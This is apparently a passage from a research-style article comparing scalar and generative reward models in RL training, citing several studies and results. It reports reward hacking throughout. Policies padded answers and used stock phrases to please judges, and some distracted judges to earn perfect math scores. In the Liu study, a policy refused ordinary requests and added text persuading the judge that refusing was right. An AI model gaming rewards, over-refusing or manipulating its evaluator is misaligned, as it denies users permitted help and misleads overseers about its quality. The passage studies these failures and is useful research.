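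The team also tried to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 new pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the known habits, added them to the original set of about 30,000, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a new policy was trained on it, reward still rose while quality fell, mostly through different habits. Dynalize can react to new habits only after they appear, and checking every answer takes extra computation.

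### A generated reward for spoken dialogue

Generative judges can base a reward on qualities that are hard to check automatically. StepFun's *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons about speech it receives as input. The company found that training on questions with checkable answers made such models accurate but terse and mechanical in conversation, so it added a generative reward model that compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same dialogue. Where a task has explicit requirements, the judge also receives written criteria. The judge rates how much better or worse the policy's reply is by choosing from several levels. Software converts that rating to a number, which PPO uses with a closeness penalty.

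The new version scored 41.2 on a test of spoken conversations over several turns, up from 24.6 for the previous version, and the average over eight benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 78.0. Spoken mathematics fell slightly, from 95.1 to 93.7. The new version also had more training before the reinforcement learning, and the report doesn't include a version trained without the generated reward, so the reward's share of the gain is unknown. All eight benchmarks grade written responses, so they only indirectly test whether the model is more natural to talk to.

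### Are generative judges harder to exploit?

Jia and colleagues provide the closest comparison with a scalar reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write, once with a scalar reward model and GRPO and once with a generative judge and rewards of +1 or −1. The policy trained with the judge improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better, according to a separate reward model. They note that policies trained on scalar rewards tend to add long explanations of how well they have met the request. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, and limiting rewards to +1 and −1 could by itself remove the incentive to seek extreme scores.

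Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled study, though without a linear head. They treated the scores of a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them, with or without writing an analysis first. They then used each judge to train new policies. The table shows how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and how gpt-oss-120b rated the policies at the end of training.

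| Judge | Agreement | Final rating of the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, analysis, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, analysis, first trained on the large model's analyses | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, analysis, first trained on the large model's analyses | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the large model on fixed answers did not predict whether policies would learn to exploit it. The 14-billion-parameter judge with criteria had higher agreement than either successful judge, but policies still learned to exploit it. Using larger judges that wrote no analysis only delayed the decline, and adding a closeness penalty did not prevent it. Judges that wrote short analyses, averaging 43 tokens, were also easier to exploit than those that wrote about 980.

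Training with the reasoning judges led to a form of reward hacking that stronger judges also missed, and this produced the high ratings in the last two rows. The team read the answers of a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B judge and found that it declined ordinary requests and added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was right. The large model accepted these answers even after the team added warnings to its instructions. GPT-4.1 also preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark.

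Even in mathematics, policies can exploit a generative judge that decides whether answers are correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that earned perfect rewards while solving almost none of the test problems, because they distracted the judge from the actual problem. This happened when the answer format was unrestricted.

These results don't support the assumption that a generative judge is safer to train against than a linear head, though their weaknesses seem to differ. The linear heads in the counselling and story experiments rewarded stock phrases and padding, while the generative judges also accepted false claims about the task or the answer's quality. This is plausible because a generative judge receives the answer in the same prompt as its instructions and can confuse the two. In both cases, the rising reward looked like success, and the problem became obvious when someone read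 a few dozen answers side by side.
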